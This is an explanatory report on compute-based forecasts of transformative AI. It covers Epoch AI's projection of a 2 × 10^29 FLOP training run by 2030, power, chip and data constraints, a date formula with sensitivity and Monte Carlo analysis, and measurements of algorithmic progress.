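These rates measure physical computation. Genewein and colleagues also include a gain of about 3 times a year from better software, which brings their conservative estimate for growth in effective compute to about 10 times a year.

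### The forecast of 2 × 10^29 FLOP

By August 2024, the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If that figure keeps growing 4 times a year, it will reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in six years, 10,000 times GPT-4's total. To find out whether physical limits would prevent a run of that size by 2030, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
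|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not a stock | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint. Training Llama 3.1 took 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI divided the power needed by 24 because it expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to halve the power, and runs to last three times as long. That leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW. Epoch AI projected that US data centres would have 90 GW by 2030, including 30 GW for AI. A company with a third of the AI capacity could supply about 8 GW to a single run by using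 80% of its share.

The run needs chips equivalent to almost 20 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that one company could get about a fifth of the world's production, so total capacity would have to reach about 100 million H100-equivalents. Its median projection reached that level. Epoch AI identified the final packaging of chips and the production of the fast memory they use as the bottlenecks.

Data is the least certain of the four. Epoch AI assumed about 20 tokens of data for each parameter, so a training run with N parameters and D tokens, which takes about 6ND FLOP, takes 0.3D². The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion, and Epoch AI expected images and video to make up the difference. How much video helps a model to reason is an open question. Epoch AI left out data generated by AI models,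 which might remove the limit but would take more computation.

Latency is the delay that buying more chips can't remove. A computer must process batches of training data one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the network, so a run of a given length can fit in only so many batches. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the resulting limit on the size of a run is still fifteen times the size of the forecast run.

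Epoch AI forecast what is feasible, but did not try to settle whether any company would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars the cluster would cost. It also assumed that utilities would add power no faster than they already planned to, which makes the power estimate cautious.

### Where the constraints stand in late 2026

AI companies have disclosed little about recent training runs, so hardware is a better check on the forecast. The chip stock is ahead of the forecast's schedule. It was equivalent to 20 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025, and would pass 100 million in mid-2027 if it kept tripling each year, or in spring 2028 if it only doubled. Sales have stayed strong. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. These counts use each chip's peak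 speed on paper, which Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* calls an imperfect proxy for real performance.

Companies are also concentrating more chips in one place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, as their owners used more chips and better ones. Epoch AI has since found that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. Meta plans a site with 3.7 million H100-equivalents for the start of 2028.

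If Meta had used all of Prometheus, a single site, for a 72-day training run as efficient as Llama 3.1's, the run would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about three times the 6 × 10^26 FLOP that the trend behind Epoch AI's forecast implies by then.

That proviso weakens the power estimate in particular. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that a company could put 80% of its capacity into one run, but it later estimated that companies split AI power about equally between training, experiments and inference. If a third of a company's capacity is available for training, a 6 GW run requires a company with 18 GW.

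OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, and the company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, a third would be 4 GW, and at the planned rate of growth that third would reach 6 GW about five months later. That is still before 2030, but it depends on OpenAI meeting its plans. The local power supply can fall short even for much smaller sites. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that Colossus, at 280 megawatts in 2025, ran on mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power.

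Genewein and colleagues think developers who run short of web text may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own actions, in simulations and in the real world.

Spending has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling. The companies that build most of the data centres are increasing their investment by only about 70% a year. AI developers can grow faster than that for a while by renting a larger share of the existing capacity.

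### The case that growth slows from about 2028

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025. If their share was 20% and they quadruple their computation each year while the world's total triples, their share will reach about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Soon after that, their computation can grow only as fast as the world's total, because their share can't exceed 100%.

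The industry could in principle speed up to match them, but most of the growth would have to come from higher spending, because price-performance improves too slowly. Epoch AI calculates that growth of 4 times a year would require investment to more than double annually. Even if investment only doubled each year from about $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

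Its own 2024 study gives a reason investors might pay. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace much of their labour would justify investments of trillions of dollars. But investors would need good evidence that such AI was close, so the supply of hardware in 2030 would depend on how well AI worked in 2028. Vinge had a similar fear, that failed software would stop the improvement of chips.

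Limits on chip manufacturing are another argument for a slowdown. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an essay on AI that improves itself, predicts that the current exponential growth will end by about 2028 because chipmakers will be running short of skilled workers and EUV machines. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Transistors no longer shrink much, and newer manufacturing processes need more EUV machine time for each wafer of chips, so the computing power made each year would grow little faster than the number of machines. A second, stronger slowdown would begin around 2032, when companies start retiring old chips nearly as fast as they install new ones.

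As a simplified example, suppose that chip output, measured in computing power, grows 2.5 times a year until 2028 and then stays flat, and that every chip lasts five years. The stock in use would grow about 1.6 times in 2029, 1.4 times in 2030 and 1.1 times in 2032, then stop growing in 2033. Growth slows gradually because even constant output adds a lot to a stock that was recently small.

Commenters on the essay doubt that output will flatten. One points to Nvidia's plans for new chips through 2028, followed by better packaging and memory, and argues that TSMC, the company that makes most advanced AI chips, will avoid repeating its 2026 and 2027 shortage of factory space. Google and Chinese companies could fill any gap that Nvidia left. The essay's author replies that these companies all need EUV machines, so a new chip design or competitor doesn't remove the constraint. *Scientific American's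 What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026 while customers were still asking for more. Whether that money helps depends on how quickly the makers of EUV machines can expand.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, builders can take a large AI data centre from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI gives about the same time for gas and solar plants. In the United States, however, a new transmission line typically takes about ten years, and new power plants have recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. A company that wants much more grid power in 2030 should already have applied for it, unless it builds its own plant on site.

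Money could run short sooner than either. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to fund further growth from savings, borrowing or new investors. In August, after studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. Demand supports that view. *Epoch AI's Is a compute crunch coming? (2026)* found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year.

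The sales figures don't yet settle the dispute. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, whose sales were not yet being reported in July.

A slowdown that begins in 2028 would affect only two years of growth in supply before 2030. If the largest training run quadrupled in size each year until 2028 and doubled each year after that, it would reach about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2030, a quarter of Epoch AI's forecast. If spending fell sharply in 2027, the shortfall would be larger, because most of the growth comes from increased spending.

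## Calculating the date and how far it moves

Once a forecaster has figures for the requirement and the supply, the date follows from a line of algebra. If supply is H0 at a start date t0 and multiplies by g every year, it reaches H0 × g^(t − t0) by year t. Setting that equal to R, solving for t and adding the lag gives the date T on which the system exists:

T = t0 + log(R/H0) / log(g) + L

In base ten, log(R/H0) is the number of orders of magnitude by which the requirement exceeds the starting supply, and log(g) is the number of orders of magnitude that supply gains in a year. Dividing the first by the second gives the wait for hardware in years. Adding L, the further wait for the system once the hardware is available, gives the total.

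R and H0 have to measure the same thing for the same builder. If R is in training FLOP, H0 must be too, and a forecaster who takes H0 from the largest company's training runs can't take g from how fast $1,000 computers improve.

### An example with fixed software

Suppose that the largest training run in mid-2025 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that the system needs 2 × 10^29. Supply quadruples each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for the largest runs of the last decade. Software stays as it was in 2025, and the lag is zero.

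- The requirement is 400 times the starting supply, and log10(400) is 2.60.
- Growth of 4 times a year adds log10(4), or 0.60, orders of magnitude a year.
- Dividing 2.60 by 0.60 gives 4.3 years, so hardware meets the requirement in about October 2029.

The starting figure is a round number chosen for the example, about three times what the trend from August 2024 would give for mid-2025. The requirement is Epoch AI's forecast of the largest run feasible by 2030, used here as if it were an estimate of what some architecture needs.

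The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Date | Years later |
|---|---|---|
| None | Late 2029 | 0 |
| Supply grows 2.5 times a year | Early 2032 | 2.2 |
| Supply grows 1.4 times a year | 2043 | 13.5 |
| Supply grows 4 times a year until mid-2028, then 1.5 times | Start of 2033 | 3.2 |
| Requirement is 1,000 times larger | Late 2034 | 5.0 |
| Starting supply is a third as large | August 2030 | 0.8 |
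| Lag is one year | Late 2030 | 1.0 |

The growth rates reflect different assumptions about spending. Sales of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A rate of 1.4 is close to the improvement in price-performance alone, so it applies to a builder whose budget doesn't grow. In the slowdown row, the builder's spending grows quickly for three years and then roughly levels off.

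Two of the smaller changes would move the date from 2029 into 2030. One is a one-year lag, which adds exactly a year whatever the other inputs are. The other is a change to the starting supply, which is hard to establish because companies have disclosed little about their recent runs.

### What an order of magnitude costs

Making R ten times larger adds one to log10(R/H0), so it delays the date by 1/log10(g) years, where g is the factor by which supply grows each year. The delay is 1.7 years if supply quadruples each year, 2.5 years if it grows by a factor of 2.5, and 6.8 years if it grows by a factor of 1.4. The delay is always about 3.3 times the doubling time of supply.

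Fast growth therefore makes the date insensitive to the amount of computation required. The medians of Cotra's six anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. With fourfold growth each year from the same starting point, and no gain from software, hardware would reach the lowest median in 2027 and the highest in 2049. This ten-trillion-fold difference in the computation required moves the date by 22 years, compared with 89 years if growth were 1.4 times each year.

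*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, calls the sensitivity of compute-based models to their inputs "extreme" and says that modest changes in the biological estimates can move the date by decades. The formula gives shifts that large only when growth is slow. An error of three orders of magnitude in R moves the date by about twenty years at a growth rate of 1.4, but by five years at a rate of 4.

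An extra order of magnitude in R delays the date only slightly as long as growth stays fast. But to reach the evolution anchor by 2049, the largest training run would have to become 200 trillion times larger than it was in mid-2025, and spending would stop growing long before that. A forecaster who says that R hardly matters is assuming that g stays high for the whole period.

An error in g also moves the date further when the wait is longer. The wait for hardware is inversely proportional to log(g), so if supply gains half as many orders of magnitude a year as expected, the wait doubles. This happens if supply doubles each year instead of quadrupling, because two doublings make one quadrupling. In the example, that would lengthen the wait from 4.3 years to 8.6 and move the date to early 2034. If the requirement were 1,000 times larger, the same error in g would add more than nine years.

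When growth slows at a known date s, from g1 to g2, the formula splits in two:

T = s + [log(R/H0) − (s − t0) × log(g1)] / log(g2) + L

The term in square brackets is the number of orders of magnitude still missing when the slowdown starts. In the example, supply grows 64-fold by mid-2028, to 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP, and must still grow by a factor of 6.25. That would take sixteen months if supply kept growing 4-fold a year, but it takes four and a half years at 1.5-fold a year. The slowdown doesn't change the date for a requirement that hardware meets before mid-2028.

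*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) finds the same pattern in a forecast of AI capabilities. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons using OpenAI's projection of its spending on computation, which slows from about 2028. Its model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued unbroken. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

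Their calculation assumes that if compute for research and training grows half as fast, time horizons will grow half as fast too. That follows if software progress depends on compute for experiments and not on labour, an assumption they call contestable. They also checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with versions of different sizes trained in the same way. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They don't consider the result decisive.

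### Why R and g have to move together

Together, the slowdown and a requirement 1,000 times larger add twenty years, which moves the date to 2050. The table of single changes makes this combined risk look smaller, because it lists 5.0 years for the larger requirement and 3.2 for the slowdown, and adding those gives only about eight years and a date of 2038.

| Growth in supply | Date if R is 2 × 10^29 | Date if R is 2 × 10^32 | Difference in years |
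|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | Late 2029 | Late 2034 | 5.0 |
| 2.5 times a year | Early 2032 | Mid-2039 | 7.5 |
| 4 times until mid-2028, then 1.5 times | Start of 2033 | Start of 2050 | 17.0 |
| 1.4 times a year | 2043 | Late 2063 | 20.5 |

The larger requirement adds three orders of magnitude to cover, and the slowdown determines how long each one takes. The extra twelve years therefore appear only in a test that changes both inputs.

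*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show what varying one input at a time misses. If a model has three uncertain inputs, their possible combinations form a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, and all the points tested lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. The date formula has three main inputs, and the very late dates are in the corner where the requirement (R) is high, growth (g) is slow and the lag (L) is long.

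Changing one input at a time can also mislead about which input matters most. Tornado diagrams, a common chart, rank inputs by how far each one moves the result. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of how analysts test models of investment decisions, criticizes moving every input by the same percentage, because this rarely reflects how uncertain each one is. In the example, raising the requirement R by 10% delays the date by about 25 days, while cutting g by 10% delays it by about four months. This makes R look unimportant, but nobody knows R to within 10%. A realistic error in R is a factor of a thousand, which would move the date more than most plausible errors in g over so short a wait.

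### From single figures to distributions

A forecaster can instead assign probabilities to a range of values for each input. Suppose the middle estimate of R is still 2 × 10^29, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true requirement is within a factor of 1,000 of the middle estimate. At growth of 4 times a year, each order of magnitude in R moves the date by 1.66 years, so the standard deviation of the date is five years, before including any uncertainty in g or L.

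One standard deviation below the middle of the distribution gives a date of late 2024, which is before the start date. The supply in mid-2025 was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 19% of the distribution lies below that. If companies have trained models of that size and none has the stated ability, those values of R are too low, at least for the software of the time. Removing them and scaling up the rest, without changing any other estimate, moves the median date from late 2029 to the start of 2031.

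Removing them completely assumes that a sufficient run would have succeeded at once. Cotra instead let the evidence fade gradually between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI, in a model described below, counted how long researchers had worked at each scale: eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. A year without success at a new scale is only weak evidence that the scale is insufficient, since researchers may still be learning how to use that much compute.

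A slowdown then stretches only one side of the distribution. These are the dates by which hardware meets the requirement with 10%, 50% and 90% probability, after removing values below the mid-2025 supply:

| Growth in supply | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year throughout | Late 2026 | Early 2031 | Late 2036 |
| 4 times until mid-2028, then 1.5 times | Late 2026 | Early 2037 | Late 2056 |

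The late date moves by twenty years, but the early date doesn't change because it falls before the slowdown. A forecaster who reports "2031, give or take five years" based on the first row leaves out most of the risk of a late date.

Uncertainty in the lag is simpler to handle because L is added at the end. If L has a standard deviation of two years and doesn't depend on the other inputs, the total standard deviation is the square root of 5² + 2², or about 5.4 years, barely more than the 5 years from R alone. At this growth rate, a forecaster can narrow the range more by working on the requirement than on the lag, though a longer expected lag still moves every date later.

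Uncertainty in g can't be added in this way because it multiplies the effect of R. Nor does a simple formula cope well with values of R that have been ruled out or with growth that slows at an unknown date. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random inputs:

1. Draw a value of R, a path for growth and a value of L from their distributions.
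2. Calculate T.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and count the share of results that fall in or before each year.

One draw in the example might combine a requirement of 10^31 with twofold annual growth and a one-year lag, which gives late 2040. Another might combine 10^28 with fivefold annual growth and a two-year lag, which gives spring 2029. The forecast probability of a system by 2030 is the share of draws that give 2030 or earlier.

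The draws for R and g shouldn't always be independent. Investors will keep paying for growth only if AI works well enough, so a very large requirement makes a slowdown in spending more likely. A simulation that draws the two separately will produce too many cases in which companies quadruple their computation every year for decades without getting what they are paying for, and too few very late dates.

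### Published simulations

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* carries out this calculation for transformative AI. It estimates the requirement by extrapolating how language models improve with more computation, up to the point where a judge could not reliably tell a long piece of a model's scientific writing from an expert's. Each simulation run draws a requirement and growth rates for spending, hardware and software. Transformative AI arrives in the first year that effective compute exceeds the requirement, so the lag is zero. The probability for a year is the percentage of runs in which transformative AI has arrived by then.

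The simulation gives a median date of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. The 90% date is so late partly because the simulation limits spending on one training run to a small share of world output, and growth slows as spending approaches that limit. Since 2025 has now passed, anyone using the model today has to remove the simulation runs that gave 2025 or earlier.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of 2036 with the default inputs of May 2023. Over the following months, according to its log, Epoch AI revised its estimates of growth in spending and software, and shifted the requirement downwards because its method gives an upper bound. The shift multiplied every requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths. A requirement of 10^32 therefore became 10^30, a reduction equivalent to more than three years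 of growth at 4 times a year.

The same post ran the model with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had closed in October 2022. Inputs from superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and experts' inputs gave 65%. Epoch AI's defaults at the time gave 70% by 2050. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* attributes most of the gap to the growth rates for software and spending, so the participants and Epoch AI disagreed mainly about g.

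When a survey asked the participants directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, the superforecasters answered 3.75% and the experts 16%. Either they gave heavy weight to obstacles that the model leaves out, such as a long lag, or they didn't believe what their own inputs implied. Either way, the model's output was a poor guide to what they thought.

A simulation can also understate the uncertainty in its dates if it varies only some of its inputs. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra gave a distribution for the requirement but a single value each for growth in price-performance, software and spending. The spread of her dates, with a median of about 2052, therefore left out all the uncertainty in g. The comment also argues that her growth rate for hardware was too optimistic. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5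 years, but over the previous decade it had halved about every 3.5 years. At the slower rate, a builder with a fixed budget would wait 11.6 years for a tenfold increase in computation, rather than 8.3.

The commenter concludes that the dates should be later and more uncertain. One respondent accepts the wider uncertainty but notes that it makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones, and so should raise the probability of AI by 2030. The respondent's view has held up better so far, since *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's overall growth rate was too low.

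Even a full simulation covers only the uncertainty in its inputs. If meeting the requirement doesn't produce the system, a wider distribution for R or g won't correct the error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts I. J. Good's 1970 forecast of an intelligent machine. He used an estimate of about 10^12 neurons in the brain, assumed that the long trend towards smaller components would continue, and expected the machine in 1993, plus or minus ten years, but it had not appeared when that range ended in 2003.

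### Choosing inputs that give 2030

A forecaster who wants a particular date can run the formula backwards. Rearranged, it gives the requirement that hardware will meet in time:

R = H0 × g^(T − t0 − L)

For a system in mid-2030, starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, the requirements are:

| Growth in supply | R with no lag | R with a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 5 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^28 |
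| 2.5 times a year | 5 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^27 |
| 1.4 times a year | 3 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^27 |

These six requirements differ by a factor of almost 400, yet all of them give the same date. Published estimates of R cover a much wider range, so a forecaster can find a defensible figure to go with almost any growth rate. A forecaster who expects AI around 2030 may do this without being dishonest, by accepting the first set of inputs that gives 2030 and questioning a set that gives 2045.

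The same fault is more obvious in the example at the start of this section. Its requirement of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was already a forecast of the supply in 2030, so using it as R is bound to give a date near 2030, and the result is not evidence of when AI will arrive. The same problem occurs whenever someone sets the requirement by estimating how large a training run companies could manage by the end of the decade.

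Saltelli and colleagues also warn that when carrying all the uncertainty through makes a result inconveniently wide, analysts may "massage" the input ranges until the output looks better. They recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the ranges. For a 2030 date, the first ranges to check are those for R and g. Cutting the standard deviation of R from three orders of magnitude to one reduces the spread from five years to less than two, assuming growth of 4 times a year. Leaving a slowdown out of the range for g removes most of the late dates.

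A reader can make that check only if the forecaster publishes at least the architecture used for R, the builder and date used for H0, the growth rate and how long it is expected to last, the lag, and a source or stated judgement for each. Fixing these inputs before calculating the date makes them harder to adjust afterwards. Cotra published conservative and aggressive forecasts alongside her best guess, with a template spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own numbers.

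The published figures must also be the ones used to produce the result. Epoch AI's main text gives an 80% range of 146% to 246% a year for growth in spending. The simulation specification in its appendix gives an 80% range of about 34% to 91%, which matches an earlier version of the model. In a simulation rebuilt from the appendix, spending would grow by less than half as many orders of magnitude a year as the main text assumes.

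The result should be a set of probabilities, because "2030" could mean a median, a most likely year or the early end of a range. In 2022, for example, Cotra's median was 2040, but she gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030. It also helps to state what would change the date. In the example, with no lag, sufficient hardware arrives after 2030 if the requirement exceeds 10^30 FLOP or if growth averages less than about threefold a year.

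Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically and independently replicated Cotra's or Davidson's model, or tested either adversarially. They recommend that people outside the organisations whose future is being forecast do both, and compare the predictions with events as evidence comes in. That comparison can start well before 2030, because the calculation also gives a predicted supply for every earlier year. In the example, the largest training run should have reached 2 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026 and should reach 8 × 10^27 by mid-2027.

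## Allowing for software that improves

The calculations above held software at its 2025 level, so only hardware could bring the date closer. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, through better designs, training methods and choices of data. This algorithmic progress lowers the requirement, R, while new hardware raises the supply, H(t), so the two meet sooner than they would if software stayed fixed.

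How much improving software brings the date forward depends on how fast it improves, which is harder to measure than the growth of hardware. Because software has no figures comparable to a chip's rated speed and price, researchers infer its rate of improvement from how much computation different programs needed to reach the same result.

### Effective compute

Forecasters usually combine the two trends into effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a base year. In an example from Open Philanthropy, which published Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software.

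Scott Alexander's essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses growth rates from Epoch AI. Each year, developers have 3.6 times as much computation for their largest training runs as the year before, and use it 3.0 times as efficiently. Suppose the largest run in the base year takes 10^26 FLOP. A year later, the largest run takes 3.6 × 10^26 physical FLOP and gets a result that would have needed about 1.08 × 10^27 with the old software, so effective compute has grown 10.8-fold. (Alexander gives 10.7, presumably from unrounded rates.) After two years it has grown about 117-fold, with a factor of 13 from hardware and 9 from software.

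If software improves by a factor of a each year, the date formula becomes:

T = t0 + log(R/H0) / (log(g) + log(a)) + L

If hardware supply quadruples each year and software efficiency triples, effective compute grows by 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. In the earlier example, which starts from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, hardware growth alone meets a requirement of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029 and one of 2 × 10^32 FLOP in late 2034. Adding the software gains moves those dates to late 2027 and autumn 2030.

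A forecaster can either divide R by the software gain each year or multiply H(t) by it, and the date comes out the same. Doing both counts the gain twice. R and H(t) also have to be measured against the same year's software. If a system needs 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 software, and software improves threefold each year, it needs only about 7 × 10^30 FLOP with 2025 software. Someone who compares the 2022 figure with the actual number of FLOP in a 2025 training run will get a date about sixteen months too late.

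John Crox, who recalculated Davidson's forecast in 2025, had to make this conversion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. He estimated that its training used about 3 × 10^25 physical FLOP, which he counted as equivalent to 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 2022 software.

Treating better software as extra computation also assumes that a multiplier can express how any future discovery changes what AI systems need. Open Philanthropy describes Davidson's framework as one in which developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current approaches, not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a discovery of that kind to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aircraft, which nobody could build in 1900 at any price but people could build in 1920.

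Alexander thinks no such shift had occurred by early 2026. The nearest candidate dates from 2024, when developers began to get better answers by letting models work through a problem at length before replying. He considers the effect too small to explain Cotra's error, but some critics think it is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The technique relies partly on inference compute, which a forecast in training FLOP doesn't include.

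### Measuring progress in software

The most direct method is to train old and new programs until they reach the same score, and compare the computation they needed. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained later networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into categories. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across six networks, the computation needed halved about every 16 months.

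The weakness of this method is that it measures progress against a fixed target. Matching AlexNet was an achievement in 2012 but an easy task by 2019. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that later research found that the apparent speed of progress varied by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Researchers may already have found most of the compute savings on an easy task while still finding large ones on a hard task.

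Older fields have longer records of software progress. Hernandez and Brown also looked at mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. From 1996 to 2017, the time leading programs took to solve a standard set of these problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* also cites a 2013 study by Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and other problems, where gains from software were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

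For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much stronger a program becomes when its hardware doubles in speed, and attributed the remaining improvement to software. She warned that the results were probably optimistic, because people are more likely to notice problems where progress is fast, and progress may be faster on problems with good measures of success.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses statistics because retraining large language models would cost too much. It relates the accuracy of 230 models at predicting text to their number of parameters, amount of training data and date. Improvement over time that size and data don't explain is counted as algorithmic progress. The study finds a gain of about 20,000-fold in nine years, or 3.0 times a year, which halves the computation needed about every eight months.

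| Task | Computation or time needed halves every | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Mixed integer programming | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| Predicting text | 8 months | 3.0 times |

The figure for language models is less secure than the others because it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. The newest models are also the largest, so a statistical model can wrongly attribute gains from size to better software. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Whitfill's argument that correcting for this may cut the total gain by about a factor of ten. That would leave a gain of about 2,000-fold in nine years, or 2.3 times a year instead of 3.0.

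Gundlach and colleagues describe the measured gain as 22,000-fold over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, an average of about 2.5-fold a year.

Another approach avoids relying on one task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place AI models and the tests they take on a single scale, using the formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that test rise. The symbol σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Because the tests overlap in difficulty, they could compare models that had never taken the same test.

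The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That rate includes gains from both hardware and software. To separate the two, researchers compare how much computation models of different ages needed to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues made this comparison and found faster algorithmic progress than earlier studies had, though their estimate was broadly consistent with those studies. A forecaster should therefore test rates above 3 times a year as well as below it.

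The single scale doesn't show differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. A measured gain in software may therefore apply to only some of the abilities AGI requires.

### Gains that need more hardware

Multiplying 3.6 by 3 assumes that software would have improved threefold even if hardware had not improved. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by trying to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from its parts.

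The researchers started with small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They removed one modern component at a time and measured how much more computation the network then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older type of network called an LSTM, gave a predicted improvement of 21.7-fold, but the actual combined improvement was 7.9-fold.

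In larger networks, most of these gains stayed about the same size, but the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to training runs of the size common in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

The other gain that grew with scale came from a change in how developers divide training computation between a larger model and more data. An influential rule from 2020 favoured larger models, but in 2022 researchers found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Following the older rule wastes little computation in small runs and more in large ones.

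The gains together come to a factor of 3,360 when extrapolated to training runs of 2023. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the better division of the budget a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total. The other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues included together contribute less than a factor of three.

This reconstruction leaves a factor of more than six unexplained. It also relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues left out some improvements that were hard to test, including better training data (up to threefold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.7-fold), because they considered the published estimates too uncertain.

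If the result holds for larger models, much of what looks like progress in software comes from hardware. If every developer had switched to the transformer in 2017 and nobody had invented anything since, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would still have grown each year as training runs got larger. A researcher would have recorded steady algorithmic progress by comparing each year's best model with an LSTM, but none by comparing it with the transformer of 2017.

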